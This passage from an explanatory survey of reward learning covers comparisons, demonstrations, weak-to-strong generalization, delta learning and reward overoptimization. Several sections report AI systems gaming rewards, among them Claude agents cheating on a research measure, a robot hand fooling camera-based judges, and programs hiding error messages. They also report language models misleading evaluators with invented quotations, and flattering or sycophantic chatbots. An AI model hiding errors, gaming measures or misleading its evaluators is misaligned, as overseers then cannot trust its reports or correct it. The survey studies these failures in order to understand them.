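The two datasets with low connectivity, which both focus on safety, produced the least accurate models. But PKU-SafeRLHF produced slightly more accurate models than HH-RLHF despite its lower connectivity. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effect of connectivity from other differences.

Coverage matters even more when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, given enough data, fitting the model finds the values whose predicted verdict rates are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

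Suppose an expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. If the data contains all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same value, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the data leaves out the pair of A and C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly, with a value gap of 2.2 in each. It then predicts that she prefers A to C 98.8% of the time, when she actually prefers C 90% of the time, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

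Pukdee and colleagues also say that the model is appropriate if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources, but may not be if someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. In a test with artificial data, they fitted the model to about 131,000 comparisons. The average error in the predicted rates was 2.8 percentage points when the true preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they did not.

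### Acting while several goals are still possible

Most methods pick one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead keep all the rewards that fit and choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the delivery example, suppose the short cut succeeds 30% of the time. If the door is worth 3, the short cut earns 0.4 less on average than the safe route. If the door is worth 10, it earns 1.7 more. A robot that has to choose one route should therefore take the short cut, because its worst average loss is 0.4 rather than 1.7.

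Their method can combine demonstrations, comparisons of runs and comparisons of whole policies, since each kind of data rules out some rewards. They tested it on a simulated three-lane road, where a user called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The program was not given these values and had to estimate how much better for Alice it is to always steer right than to always steer left. The true difference was 0.39.

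The program received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of runs. The rewards that fitted this data gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The program chose the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward that fitted the data could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Since the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the six pieces of data do not show which policy is better for Alice. Lazzati and Metelli's method reveals this uncertainty, so a user can decide whether to collect more data.

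### One formula for all three kinds of guidance

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of guidance as a choice from a set of options. The probability that the person chooses option c from the set C is

P(c) = exp(η·r(c)) / (sum of exp(η·r(c′)) over all options c′ in C)

Here r(c) is the return of the behaviour that option c stands for, and η is the person's reliability, as in the formula for the noisily rational demonstrator. In a comparison, C contains the two behaviours on the screen, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model when η is 1. In a demonstration, C contains every run the person could have performed.

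With a hand-designed reward, C contains all the rewards the designer might have written. Each one stands for the behaviour it produces in her test environments. So a written reward still leaves something to infer. If the designer tested hers only on dry floors, the robot should not assume it is also right for wet ones. The formula also covers switching a robot off, which is a choice between letting it continue and making it stand still.

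The formula also shows why one demonstration can teach so much. If a reliable person picks one run out of 1,000, the robot learns that this run is at least as good as each of the other 999. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of guidance at first, when the robot knew little about the reward. Comparisons became more informative later, for fine-tuning.

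Demonstrations and comparisons differ in how many options the person chooses from, and also in whether the robot knows what those options were. In a comparison, the robot knows both options because it showed them to the person. In a demonstration, it has to guess which runs the person could have performed, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

For example, the robot can draw different conclusions from the same recording of the demonstrator who turned back at state 6 in the row of ten states. If it assumes that she could have gone to state 10, it infers that she did not want to. If it assumes that she could only choose among runs that end by state 6, it learns nothing about state 10.

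The robot also needs to know η, the expert's reliability, which may differ between kinds of guidance. A weak expert can have a high η when she compares runs and an η near zero when she tries to perform the task, so her demonstrations contain almost no information about what she wants. Comparisons and demonstrations therefore still differ in the options and the reliability that the robot assumes. When the robot is unsure whether she turned back by choice, it can go to state 10 itself and ask her which run was better.

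## Can the learner become better than its expert?

A robot that learns from comparisons can keep improving for as long as its expert can tell a better run from a worse one, whereas a robot that copies her can do only roughly what she does. For example, the demonstrator who turns back at state 6 can still see that a run to state 7 got further than hers, and she can make the same judgement at states 8, 9 and 10.

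This argument needs three things to be true:

- The expert judges the task better than she performs it.
- The learner can find behaviour that is better than hers.
- The verdicts stay correct for behaviour better than anything she has judged so far.

Some tasks are much easier to judge than to do. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, although solving it may take an hour. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that most computer scientists believe some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find (P ≠ NP). For other tasks, the difference is small. To judge whether a translation from Finnish is accurate, a person needs most of the knowledge that the translator needed.

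An expert can keep the verdicts correct by judging new behaviour as the learner improves, as in APRIL and in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Otherwise, the learner has to extrapolate from her verdicts on poor behaviour. Whether it can do this depends on how it describes a run. When it had a separate weight for each state, verdicts on runs to states 2, 5 and 9 gave it no information about state 10. If it describes a run by the highest state reached, it can predict from verdicts on runs to states 2 and 5 that she would prefer a run to state 10.

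### Extrapolating from poor demonstrations

In 2019, two methods tested this kind of extrapolation with neural networks. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 runs from a program that was still learning to play and ranked them by their true scores, which gave 66 pairs. Using the Bradley–Terry loss, they trained a network on short excerpts from two runs at a time to give the excerpt from the better run a higher total reward. They hid the score display so that the network could not read the score from it. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, without further comparisons.

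*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which ranks runs without human help. D-REX trains a program to copy the demonstrator, then runs it with varying numbers of its actions replaced by random ones. It ranks runs with fewer random actions higher, on the assumption that random actions make a run worse, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

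The two methods started from different demonstrations:

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
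| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

Both methods beat their best demonstration on all but one game. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three training runs. In Space Invaders, the T-REX network gave its highest reward to a screen with no aliens left, which no demonstration had ever reached.

Some of the high scores are weaker evidence that the learner learned the goal. In Q*bert, the reward that T-REX learned matched the true score poorly, but the policy happened to find a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge. In the same game, D-REX used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX also failed on a simulated four-legged robot, which covered a distance of 7, while the best demonstration covered 55.

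Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with human rankings and human demonstrations. In the first test, online workers ranked the runs by watching videos, and their majority verdicts agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where agreement was lowest. In the second test, T-REX learned from novice players' demonstrations, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best novice on three games out of five, but did worse than the novices on Ms Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge, which involve finding a way through a maze.

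### When does extrapolation work?

Brown and colleagues prove that the learned policy will beat the demonstrator if

(best possible return) − (demonstrator's return) > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ measures how much the learned policy differs from the best one in the features it collects. A worse demonstrator is therefore easier to beat. The demonstrator who turns back at state 6 earns 0, while the best return is about 0.39. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward may be wrong by at most 0.019 in any state, even if ε_Φ is zero. The condition is hard to use in advance, because nobody can calculate either error without knowing the true reward.

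Ranking by noise can also go wrong. Suppose a program copies this demonstrator in runs of 200 steps and spends most of each run in states 5 and 6. A robot that moves at random needs 90 steps on average to reach state 10, so it usually gets there within a run. D-REX would rank the random run lower, because it assumes that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour, and it would learn that states 7 to 10 are bad. The assumption is false here, but no one could tell that from her demonstrations.

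*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) similarly objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. It adds that both methods learn the reward once and keep it fixed, so the new policy may reach states the demonstrations never covered, where the reward can be wrong.

An early remedy was to measure this uncertainty. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, sampled 100,000 reward functions that fit the rankings, instead of one. This took about five minutes on a laptop because it changed only the last layer of a trained network. The program can use the samples to calculate a lower bound that a policy's return is very likely to exceed. A policy with a high average return but a low bound may be exploiting errors in the reward.

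### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a harder case, in which the teacher judges badly too. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples.
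2. They trained a much larger model on these labels, including the mistakes.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, its student 75% and the student trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

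In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models trained on labels from weaker teacher models almost always outperformed those teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their teacher's performance and their own when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This result is the most relevant to learning from comparisons, but Burns and colleagues did not train a policy with the resulting reward models.

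Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its teacher because it already knows much of what it needs from earlier training, and the teacher's labels show it which part of that knowledge to use. The teacher's mistakes are harder to learn, and larger students copied fewer of them. When the gap between teacher and student was large, though, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the mistakes. They therefore added a term to the training that rewards the student for trusting its own confident predictions. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

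*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses students that learn a reward from a weaker model, and likewise assumes that the students already have relevant knowledge. A swarm robot that starts with a random network has no such knowledge.

In 2026, AI agents improved one of these results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment with two small Qwen models and a chat dataset. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic also found that the agents cheated on the measure in ways the researchers had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production.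 *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) warns that a reward model trained by a weak teacher may also lose its advantage when the preferences differ from those in its training data.

### Learning from two poor answers

A language model can also improve by comparing two answers that are both worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, first showed this with something easy to count. A small Llama model used 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average. They trained copies of it on answers with two or three headings, either by imitation or with direct preference optimization:

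| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate the examples made it worse, closer to their level. Training it on comparisons taught it that more headings are better, but the pairs didn't show how many were too many, so it turned almost every word into a heading.

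They then applied the idea to the general quality of answers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 57.2 on 11 standard tests. They trained it to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 45.8. This raised its average to 63.4. Training it instead on the original developers' data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, raised the average to 63.0. The average rose to 59.3 even when the preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from an even smaller one.

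The program always labelled the larger model's answer as better, without anyone judging the answers individually. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of those labels in the best dataset. So the expert contributed only one judgement, that the larger model is usually better.

#### Why the difference teaches

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier that answers yes-or-no questions. We can picture each classifier as an arrow of length 1. Its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct arrow, and falls from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's moves its arrow, on average, in the direction

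(better teacher's arrow) − (worse teacher's arrow)

Let α_c be the cosine of the angle between the better teacher's arrow and the correct arrow, and α_r the same cosine for the worse teacher. Subtracting the worse teacher's arrow from the better teacher's leaves a component of α_c − α_r along the correct arrow. This component is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad. Errors the teachers share cancel out in the subtraction.

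Suppose the student is right 79.5% of the time, the better teacher 74.7% and the worse teacher 56.4%, and that their errors are unrelated. The cosines between their arrows and the correct one are then 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. If the student's arrow moves by 0.15 times the difference between the better teacher's arrow and the worse teacher's, its accuracy rises to 80.2%. If it moves by the whole difference, its accuracy falls to 74.4%, because it also picks up many of the teachers' errors. So the student can learn something from the pair that neither teacher could provide alone, as long as training stops early enough.

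The student improves at first if

(α_c − α_r)·(1 − α₀²) > α₀·s

where α₀ is the student's own cosine, and s measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. If the arrows have many dimensions and the errors are random, s is close to zero. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be less independent than this.

#### Pairs that do not help

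A difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers is not always enough to improve the learner. When Geng and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, the learner got worse. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that this drop does the most harm when even the rejected answers are much better than the learner's own, because the learner then learns to avoid good behaviour.

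Later results are also mixed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes how the developers used the method to make answers that had stopped being useful for training useful again, by pairing them with worse ones. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that the method also works for reasoning. Pairs of answers from two weaker models improved a student about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 that a program had checked for correctness.

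*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that checking the final answer revealed a clear difference between the two answers in only 18% to 24% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, both answers were wrong. Pairs from one family of models failed to improve a stronger student. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a varied preference dataset raised a small Qwen model's average score by 3.2 points, while five datasets that each came from a single pair of models raised it by an average of only 0.55 points.

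The student may also learn differences that nobody wanted it to. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a habit of agreeing with the user can spread this way, even through data on neutral subjects.

### Why learn a judge first?

Training a reward model and then using it to improve the policy takes more work than direct preference optimization, but often gives better results. This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons, so it cannot add information about what the expert wants. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the best fit.

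In practice, experiments still found a gap between learning through a reward model and learning directly from comparisons. Both approaches trained language models to summarise online posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimisation method. With a reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy learned to prefer the top one to the bottom one. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries more often than those from the direct approach, by about 10 to 12 percentage points. A reward model could even improve a policy that had already learned directly from the same comparisons.

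Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging behaviour is easier to learn than producing it. In their example of a maze, a program learning to judge runs needs to learn that those that reach the goal without going through walls are better than the rest. A program learning a policy directly needs to learn which way to go from every square. A limited number of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn a good judge but too few to learn a good policy. Reinforcement learning then uses the judge to find what to do in each situation, and has to consider only policies that are best according to some simple judge.

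One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as one of the same size. Another is that the advantage nearly disappeared when Swamy and colleagues removed the gap between judging and doing:

- For summaries of only two words, writing is about as simple as judging, and the reward model improved the results by at most about one percentage point.
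- When they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference summary, the reward model did not help at all. To judge by this score, a program has to know the reference summary for each post, and then it could simply write that summary.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish with unlimited comparisons, since these would show directly what to do in every situation. In the experiments, the gap stayed about the same when more data was added, which suggests that closing it in summarisation would take far more comparisons than were available. Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations and found the least evidence against this one, but nearly all their experiments used summarisation.

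### Is there a ceiling on imitation?

Recent theory suggests that the limit on learning from demonstrations is less strict than it seems. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider a learner that sees questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator. It never sees a reward, but it has a list of N possible reward functions that includes the true one. They give a method that guarantees, with high probability,

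learner's average reward ≥ demonstrator's average reward − ε

If the demonstrator always gives a best answer, the method needs about log(N)/ε demonstrations, ignoring constants, where N is the number of possible rewards. With N at a million and ε at 0.01, this is about 1,400. The usual way of training on demonstrations, which maximises the probability of the demonstrator's exact answers, can fail in the same setting. A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording, and a learner trying to reproduce the demonstrator's choice among them must learn far more than what makes a solution correct.

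Imperfect demonstrators are harder to learn from. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that the number of demonstrations needed to reach error ε then grows in proportion to 1/ε² in the worst case, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. But if the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε again. In the example with a million rewards, about 7,000 demonstrations (constants included) are enough for 95% confidence, however bad the demonstrator is.

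These guarantees set a minimum for the learner's performance but no maximum. Chakraborty and Ma note that the learner may outperform the demonstrator. Suppose one of two answers to a question is correct, and the demonstrator gives answer A 52% of the time and answer B 48%. If the learner can assume she is right more often than wrong, it needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be 95% sure which answer she favours. It can then give the correct answer every time, although she gives it only 52% of the time.

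Without that assumption, B could be the correct answer. A learner that always gave A would then always be wrong, while she would be right 48% of the time. To be sure of matching her whichever answer is correct, the learner has to give A 52% of the time and B 48%, which means copying her.

The limit therefore comes from the learner's uncertainty about the reward. The learner can be sure of beating the demonstrator only if some policy does better than hers under every reward that is still possible. Syed and Schapire made this possible by assuming that the designer knows which features are good, and D-REX similarly relies on the assumption that noise makes behaviour worse.

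In the row of states, suppose the reward is either "only state 10 counts" or "further right is better". A robot that goes right to state 10 does better under both rewards than the demonstrator, who turns back at state 6. If the reward could also be "she likes being in states 5 and 6", no policy does better than hers under all three, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. But if she reliably prefers a run that goes on to state 7 to her own, that single comparison rules out the third reward, and the robot can safely go further than she does.

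## When does comparing fail as well?

A comparison can correct the robot only if the expert can tell two runs apart and prefers the better one. At the start of training, she often can't tell them apart, because a robot acting at random usually fails, and most of its failures look alike.

### When every run is equally bad

Akrour and colleagues point out in *Programming by Feedback* that a user may soon decide that the program's first attempts are equally useless. Her answers then become inconsistent, the program learns little from them, and its next attempts are no better.

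The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case. The player has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. A random player almost never gets that far, so a judge who goes by the score has no reason to prefer one clip over another.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, solved this problem with demonstrations. An expert first played each game a few times, and they trained a policy to imitate her. A judge then compared short clips of the policy's play, and training continued as in Christiano and colleagues' work. In most experiments, the judge was a program that judged clips by the game's score and made up to 6,800 comparisons per game.

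| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Large improvement; comparisons alone led to no progress |
| Hero | Large improvement; without demonstrations, extra comparisons did not help |
| Q*bert | 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without |
| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | No significant difference |
| Seaquest | Unclear |
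| Enduro | Harmful, because the expert played rather badly |

A single demonstrated game was typically enough for a significant improvement. Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried to get more from each demonstration. Their program paired clips from the demonstrations with clips of the agent's early play, and recorded the demonstration as better without asking anyone. This helped in the three games where finding the first points is hardest. It hurt performance in Breakout, because the human player had not used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

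In this study, comparisons without demonstrations failed to get a random agent started. The contractors favoured clips in which the agent headed somewhere promising, but the learned reward then trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Judges had more success in the Enduro experiment of Christiano and colleagues, where any progress towards overtaking was easy to see.

Developers of language models use the same order. For example, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, first trained a model to imitate written answers and arguments, then trained it with a learned reward. After the imitation stage, such a model writes well enough for the differences between its answers to be meaningful when anyone compares them.

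Learning can't start from demonstrations when nobody can do the task, as with a robot swarm. The designer can then only make the first runs easier to tell apart. Akrour and colleagues did this in 2011 by using varied random behaviours, and Wilson and colleagues did it by choosing the starting states.

A poor demonstration may still be enough to begin with, since its purpose is to produce runs worth comparing. But the program should eventually stop imitating it. Ibarz and colleagues kept the demonstrations in the training data throughout, so the Enduro agent had to keep imitating a player it could easily beat.

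### Mistakes between similar runs

Once the robot's runs differ, the expert can rank them, but she still makes mistakes when two runs are close in value. *Programming by Feedback* describes these mistakes with a simple formula. Let z be the true value of run A minus the true value of run B, and let δ be the gap beyond which she never makes a mistake. The probability that she prefers A is

- 0 if z is below −δ
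- (δ + z) / (2δ) if z is between −δ and δ
- 1 if z is above δ

If δ is 0.2 and A is better by 0.1, she prefers A 75% of the time. If A is better by 0.3, she always prefers A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she always has some chance of making a mistake, however large the gap.

The program does not know δ. It assumes that δ takes a new value for every verdict, and that all values between 0 and some maximum M are equally likely. Akrour and colleagues explain in *Interactive Robot Education* why they did not assume a single fixed δ: one unusually large mistake could then prevent the program from working out the preferences of an otherwise consistent expert. A changing δ also allows for an expert who changes her mind, or for several experts taking turns. Averaging over all values of δ gives

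P(A preferred to B) = 1/2 + (z / 2M)·(1 + ln(M / |z|))

for gaps up to M. Beyond M, the program treats a mistake as impossible.

Random mistakes of this kind do limited damage, because the likely ones lose little. Suppose M is 1. When two runs differ by 0.01, the expert picks the wrong one almost half the time, but each mistake loses only 0.01. When they differ by 0.9, a mistake would lose far more, but she almost never makes one. The average loss is greatest, at about 0.05, when the runs differ by about 0.28 and she picks the wrong one 18% of the time. In general, the average loss from one verdict is never more than about M/20.

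#### A learner that expects mistakes

Mistakes also depend on which runs the program shows. Akrour and colleagues studied this in a grid of 25 squares, where a robot had to get from the centre to a corner. Half of its moves failed at random. A square's value halved with each step away from the goal. A simulated expert made mistakes according to the formula, with a maximum M of 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The learner assumed a value of M that was either correct or too high. If the value was too high, the learner was distrustful, meaning that it expected more mistakes than the expert would make on the same pairs.

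The robot learned faster from a more reliable expert. But the robot's distrust caused the same expert to make more mistakes. According to the 2015 slides by Sebag and colleagues, a learner that trusted a mildly incompetent expert did better in the short run than one that distrusted a more competent expert.

A feedback loop explains this. A distrustful learner changes its utility estimate only a little after each verdict, so the estimate is still rough when it chooses the next run. It therefore tends to show the expert pairs of runs that are close in value, which are the pairs she gets wrong. Even the most reliable expert, whose M is 1/4, is wrong about 24% of the time when two runs differ by 0.05, though she never makes a mistake when they differ by 0.3. A trusting learner soon finds runs that are clearly better than the old ones, so the expert makes fewer mistakes and the learner learns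 even faster.

The expert was a program, so it did not get bored or annoyed by bad questions. A person might get bored or annoyed, which would make the loop stronger. But the advantage of trust was temporary. In *Interactive Robot Education*, the distrusted expert with an M of 1/4 still led the robot to its goal sooner than the trusted expert with an M of 1/2.

The experiment also does not show that more trust is always better, since no learner trusted its expert more than she deserved. Too much trust could be worse than too little. If the learner assumes that M is 1/4 and the expert makes a mistake on two runs that differ by 0.4, the formula gives her true preferences a probability of zero, and no later verdict can raise that probability.

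### When the worse run looks better

Comparing can fail when people's mistakes are not random. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. People judged it from videos taken by a single camera, and they could not easily tell how far away things were. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it looked as if it was grasping the object when it was not touching it.

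Some clips happened to show the robot's hand in front of the object, people preferred them, and the reward model gave a high reward to whatever looked like that. This can happen without the robot wanting to deceive anyone. To address it, OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

#### Why more comparisons do not help

Extra comparisons average out random errors, but they reinforce any bias that the judges share. Suppose that careless judges prefer the worse of two runs 40% of the time. The majority of 101 independent verdicts will then favour the better run about 98% of the time. If the camera angle instead leads judges to prefer the worse run 60% of the time, the majority will favour the *worse* run about 98% of the time. Hiring more judges doesn't correct this bias if they all watch the same video.

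*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves a general version of this. The expert sees only part of each run, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the run by its average value under that belief. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard preference learning then finds the policy whose runs look best to her on average, which may not be the policy whose runs are best.

In one of its examples, a program installs software while a user reads the log. In our made-up numbers, a successful installation is worth 3, doing nothing is worth 0, and a failure is worth −1 if the log shows it. A failure is worth −2 if the program hides the error message, because the user then doesn't know that anything is wrong. We also assume that half of all attempts fail.

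If the program never hides errors, its attempts are worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and the user judges them correctly. If it hides them, its attempts are worth (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, but after a hidden failure the user sees an empty log. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the program hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, she values the empty log at 0.1·(−2) = −0.2. Hiding errors then appears to her to be worth (3 − 0.2)/2 = 1.4, so training will favour hiding them. Showing errors will look better to her only if she thinks the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is more than 50%.

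The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better because it makes the expert overestimate it more than she would overestimate the best policy. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, where a policy wastes effort on proving that it did well. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. If an expert is too suspicious of short logs, a program may learn to produce needlessly long ones. When the expert's observations involve no chance and preference learning settles on a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must have at least one of these faults.

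In principle, a program can correct for the expert's limited view if it is given a model of what she sees and what she concludes from it. The researchers tried this on four small test cases in which standard preference learning failed, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the expert's comparisons did not contain enough information to identify the right policy. The correction also needs an accurate description of her beliefs, which nobody has for a real person judging a complicated task.

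#### Are people misled in practice?

Wen and colleagues tested whether training with human feedback makes a language model better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

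| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions; reward model trained on people's comparisons of chatbot answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Story questions; reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs; reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

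People accepted the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall, although the answers were rarely more correct. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and their arguments contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazy.

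The evidence that ordinary preference training causes this is weaker than it appears from the table. Only the first row uses a reward learned from comparisons. In the third row, a fixed rule stands in for a hurried evaluator. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique based on the study's code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also found serious problems with the story task. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases was not enough to answer the question, so it could learn little except to sound convincing.

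Chandna and colleagues repeated the training from the first row with full stories and a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the improved model's wrong answers may also have become more convincing. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The two studies suggest that this incentive is strongest when the model can't find the right answer or the judge can't recognise it. If both can, giving the right answer is the easier way to win approval.

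Newer work looks at people who know little about the task, and so resemble the weak expert more closely than the experienced readers do. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a chatbot that tends to agree with its users misled novices trying to solve problems. The study compared two versions of the chatbot, one built to be more flattering than the other. On questions that contained a misconception, the flattering version was more approving than the other 90% of the time. Because the researchers made it flattering on purpose, the study shows how such behaviour affects people, but not how often preference training produces it.

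### Pushing a learned reward too far

Even if the expert's verdicts are all correct, the reward model learns from a limited number of them, so some of its scores will be too high and others too low. A policy trained to maximise the score will tend towards behaviours whose scores are too high.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the answer's quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The top answer will score about 4.6 above the average, but on average only half of that comes from quality and the rest from error. Here the chosen answer still gets better as the number of answers grows. Real errors can be worse, because a policy under strong training may start to produce behaviour unlike anything the expert has judged. The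 errors on such behaviour can be larger than any real difference in quality, and further training then makes the behaviour worse.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents could exploit a learned reward in Atari games. They trained new agents on reward models that came from successful runs and were no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. An agent can exploit a hand-designed reward in the same way, but a learned reward is easier to repair. When the judge kept comparing new clips, she saw the bad behaviour and ranked it lower, and the problem did not last.

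#### How far is too far?

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for language models, using a large reward model in place of the human judge. They tracked how far a policy had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, K. As K increased, the policy's true reward at first grew in proportion to √K, then fell. Later research found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimization.

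Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy that has learned from M comparisons can improve on the starting model by at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is small, the policy stays too close to the starting model to use everything the comparisons have taught it. If K is larger than the logarithm, moving further away cannot bring any more improvement, and with an imperfect reward model it may do harm.

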